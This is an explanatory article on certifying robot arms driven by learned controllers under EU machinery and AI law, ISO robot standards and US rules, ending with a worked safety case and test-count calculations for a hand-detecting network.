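Designers commonly let the network move the arm while a conventional safety function enforces the motion envelope. An assessor then examines the safety function, including its filter, sensors and brakes, and assumes the network could output anything at any time. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers three uses of AI: this arrangement, AI inside a safety function, and AI as a tool for developing one. As a technical report, it contains guidance rather than requirements, which the committee intends to supply in a follow-up specification, TS 22440.

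This design settles the question of collisions, as far as the assumptions about people hold, and retraining the network normally doesn't affect the certification.

It leaves the hot coffee, the knife and the dropped block to the risk assessment. The developer can't list "the network has learned to keep cups level" as a measure against the coffee hazard unless she is prepared to defend the network as a safeguard. She is better off with measures that don't depend on the network, such as lids on the cups, a gripper that holds on when the power fails, and an operating domain that excludes blades.

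Europeans haven't fully agreed on whether a robot may work without a fence. According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France argued that a planned revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine risk assessment, conflicts with a legal requirement for physical guards. The revision would allow alternatives where guards aren't practical. Others objected that physical guards shouldn't be the only option allowed, and the group agreed that the draft standard needs work.

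### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that manufacturers can still assess most products themselves. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), lists six categories that a third party must assess. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components that protect people through full or partial "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems embedded in them. For these machines, the third party assesses only the embedded systems.

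A recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) adds that software sold separately counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function, so a safety filter sold as a program counts as one.

Both machine-learning categories concern networks that protect people. The network that swings the arm can have billions of parameters and still need no third party, as long as nobody relies on it for protection. For the sorting table, the outcome depends on the design:

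| Design | Third-party assessment because of machine learning? |
| --- | --- |
| Learned controller, light curtain stops the arm | No |
| Learned controller, conventional filter, laser scanner | No |
| Learned controller, filter with a hand-detecting network frozen after training | Disputed |
| The same, but the detector keeps learning at the table | Yes |
| Learned controller alone, frozen, trusted to avoid hands | Disputed |

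This gives developers a good incentive to use simple sensors, but the most capable and least understood part of the robot may also reach the market with only the manufacturer's own assurance that it is safe.

Manufacturers still have to vouch for a good deal themselves. Annex III of the regulation, which contains the safety requirements, comes close to requiring a motion envelope. It obliges manufacturers of self-evolving machines with some autonomy to design the control system so that it doesn't cause actions outside the machine's defined task and movement space.

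According to the recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when selling the machine. Anyone who later makes a change the manufacturer didn't foresee has to carry out a new conformity assessment if the change creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs significant new protective measures. A developer who plans monthly retraining should therefore describe it in the original risk assessment. A customer who fine-tunes the arm to sort kitchen knives may take on the manufacturer's duties without realising it.

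### Does a frozen network evolve?

Most networks stop learning before the product ships. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether a hand detector with fixed parameters falls into either of the two categories.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that even a frozen network counts, because its behaviour was learned and learning is the source of the unpredictability. The article refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any. Intertek also sells assessments of AI systems, so it has an interest in this view.

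The wording favours the narrower reading. If every trained network counted, "self-evolving" would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The recitals also fit a machine that changes after it is sold, since they describe machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour.

The purpose of the law supports Intertek's reading. A detector trained on data without gloves is just as dangerous on its first day whether it is frozen or still learning, and its manufacturer will find the gap just as hard to notice. A detector that keeps learning can also get worse after passing its tests. That is a reason for additional checks on such detectors, but it doesn't make frozen ones safe.

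Official guidance on AI-powered safety functions remains unsettled. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is writing the Commission's guide to the regulation, reported a "wide variety of positions" on them in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026, covering cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had still not fully approved the AI chapter, about ten weeks before the regulation applies.

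The guide won't be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). Until the court rules, a developer with a frozen hand detector would be prudent to pay for the assessment. Otherwise, if the court later adopts the broad reading, she will have sold machines without an obligatory check.

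It is less clear what the assessor would check the detector against. At the same 2025 meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies wasn't aware of any machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems. A year later, the European Commission was close to finishing a review of about 670 standards, and planned to restrict those that don't cover new requirements such as AI safety.

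### The AI Act after the 2026 omnibus

The EU AI Act's strict rules for "high-risk" systems were originally going to apply directly to AI safety components in machinery. In July 2026, an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

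One of the requirements to be carried over is Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These properties are close to the four that Ashmore and colleagues proposed, with "representative" in place of "balanced". A developer who deliberately includes hands in half of her recordings will have to explain why the dataset is still representative. The Commission must also carry over rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

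Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change for leaving machinery without equivalent AI-specific rules for two years. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, and leaves no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The objection to the two-year gap is weaker than it sounds, because the omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation also requires some self-evolving machines to record data on safety-related decisions already. A better reason for concern is that the Commission has yet to settle the new requirements, which could be weaker than the originals.

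The omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. In the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger somebody. The sorting arm's controller has no safety function, but it could still be a safety component under the AI Act because its failure can drive the arm into a hand.

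This may change little in practice. A safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment under the law that covers it, and a robot arm with a light curtain doesn't need one. The outcome would differ if a court decided that the arm's hand detector needs such an assessment.

### Robots that balance and robots in homes

A humanoid that folds laundry in a flat falls outside ISO 10218. It will also fall outside ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots, which ISO limits to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. In June 2026 ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft, an early stage at which the committee's members comment on the text. ISO also plans a second part on integrating such robots into an application.

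The relevant standard for homes and shops is ISO 13482 on service robots, published in 2014. The draft revision from ISO (2024) has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions, with separate subclauses on safe design, safeguarding and verification. It also has a normative annex on the required performance of safety functions. Voting on the draft closed in November 2024, but ISO had not published the new edition by the spring of 2026. Some customers will therefore receive household robots that balance on two legs before suitable standards are available.

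### The position in the United States

No federal agency approves industrial robots before they go on sale in the United States, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218, is voluntary, but an employer who ignored it would have a harder position to defend after an accident.

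In Europe, the manufacturer must compile a technical file before selling the robot. In the United States, much of the legal pressure falls on the employer after something has gone wrong. Neither system requires the manufacturer of a learned controller to publish how often the robot arm touched someone in tests.

### A safety case for the sorting table

Suppose the developer uses a camera with a hand-detecting network and a reachability shield, and permits no contact with the arm while it is moving. Her top claim is that the arm makes a dangerous contact at most once in a million hours when used at this table with one seated adult and wooden blocks.

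| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Weakest link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The envelope is strict enough | Separation formula, measured stopping distance | Hands can move faster than 1.6 m/s |
| The shield keeps the arm inside it | Proof, code review, hardware at level d | The proof covers only people the system has detected |
| The detector's training data are sufficient | An AMLAS argument with counts of gloves, sleeves and directions | Nobody thought of the ruler |
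| The tests show that it detects hands | Millions of varied reaches by a dummy hand | The dummy may not move or look like a person |
| Other hazards are under control | Light blocks, no blades, no open cups | Somebody starts using the arm for something else |

The hardware's dangerous failures and the detector's misses must together stay within the allowance. If the hardware fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, as in the earlier calculation, it uses a tenth of the allowance. At six reaches an hour, the detector can then miss at most one reach in 6.7 million, assuming that every miss leads to a dangerous contact. Showing this would take about 20 million reaches without a miss.

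The developer can reduce this number by also testing the learned controller. If the arm strikes at most one in 100 of the hands that the detector misses, the detector can miss one reach in 67,000, and 200,000 clean reaches are enough. A single rig making a reach every ten seconds would need 23 days. To support the one-in-100 figure, she needs about 300 trials without a strike, all using hands that the detector actually missed, because a glove that makes the detector fail may well make the controller fail too.

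But her safety case would then depend on the network's behaviour, and she would have to repeat those 300 trials after every retraining. These are modest drawbacks given that the detector would need only a hundredth as many tests. She should also set a date for reviewing the last row of the table, preferably by visiting the workshop to see what the arm is sorting.
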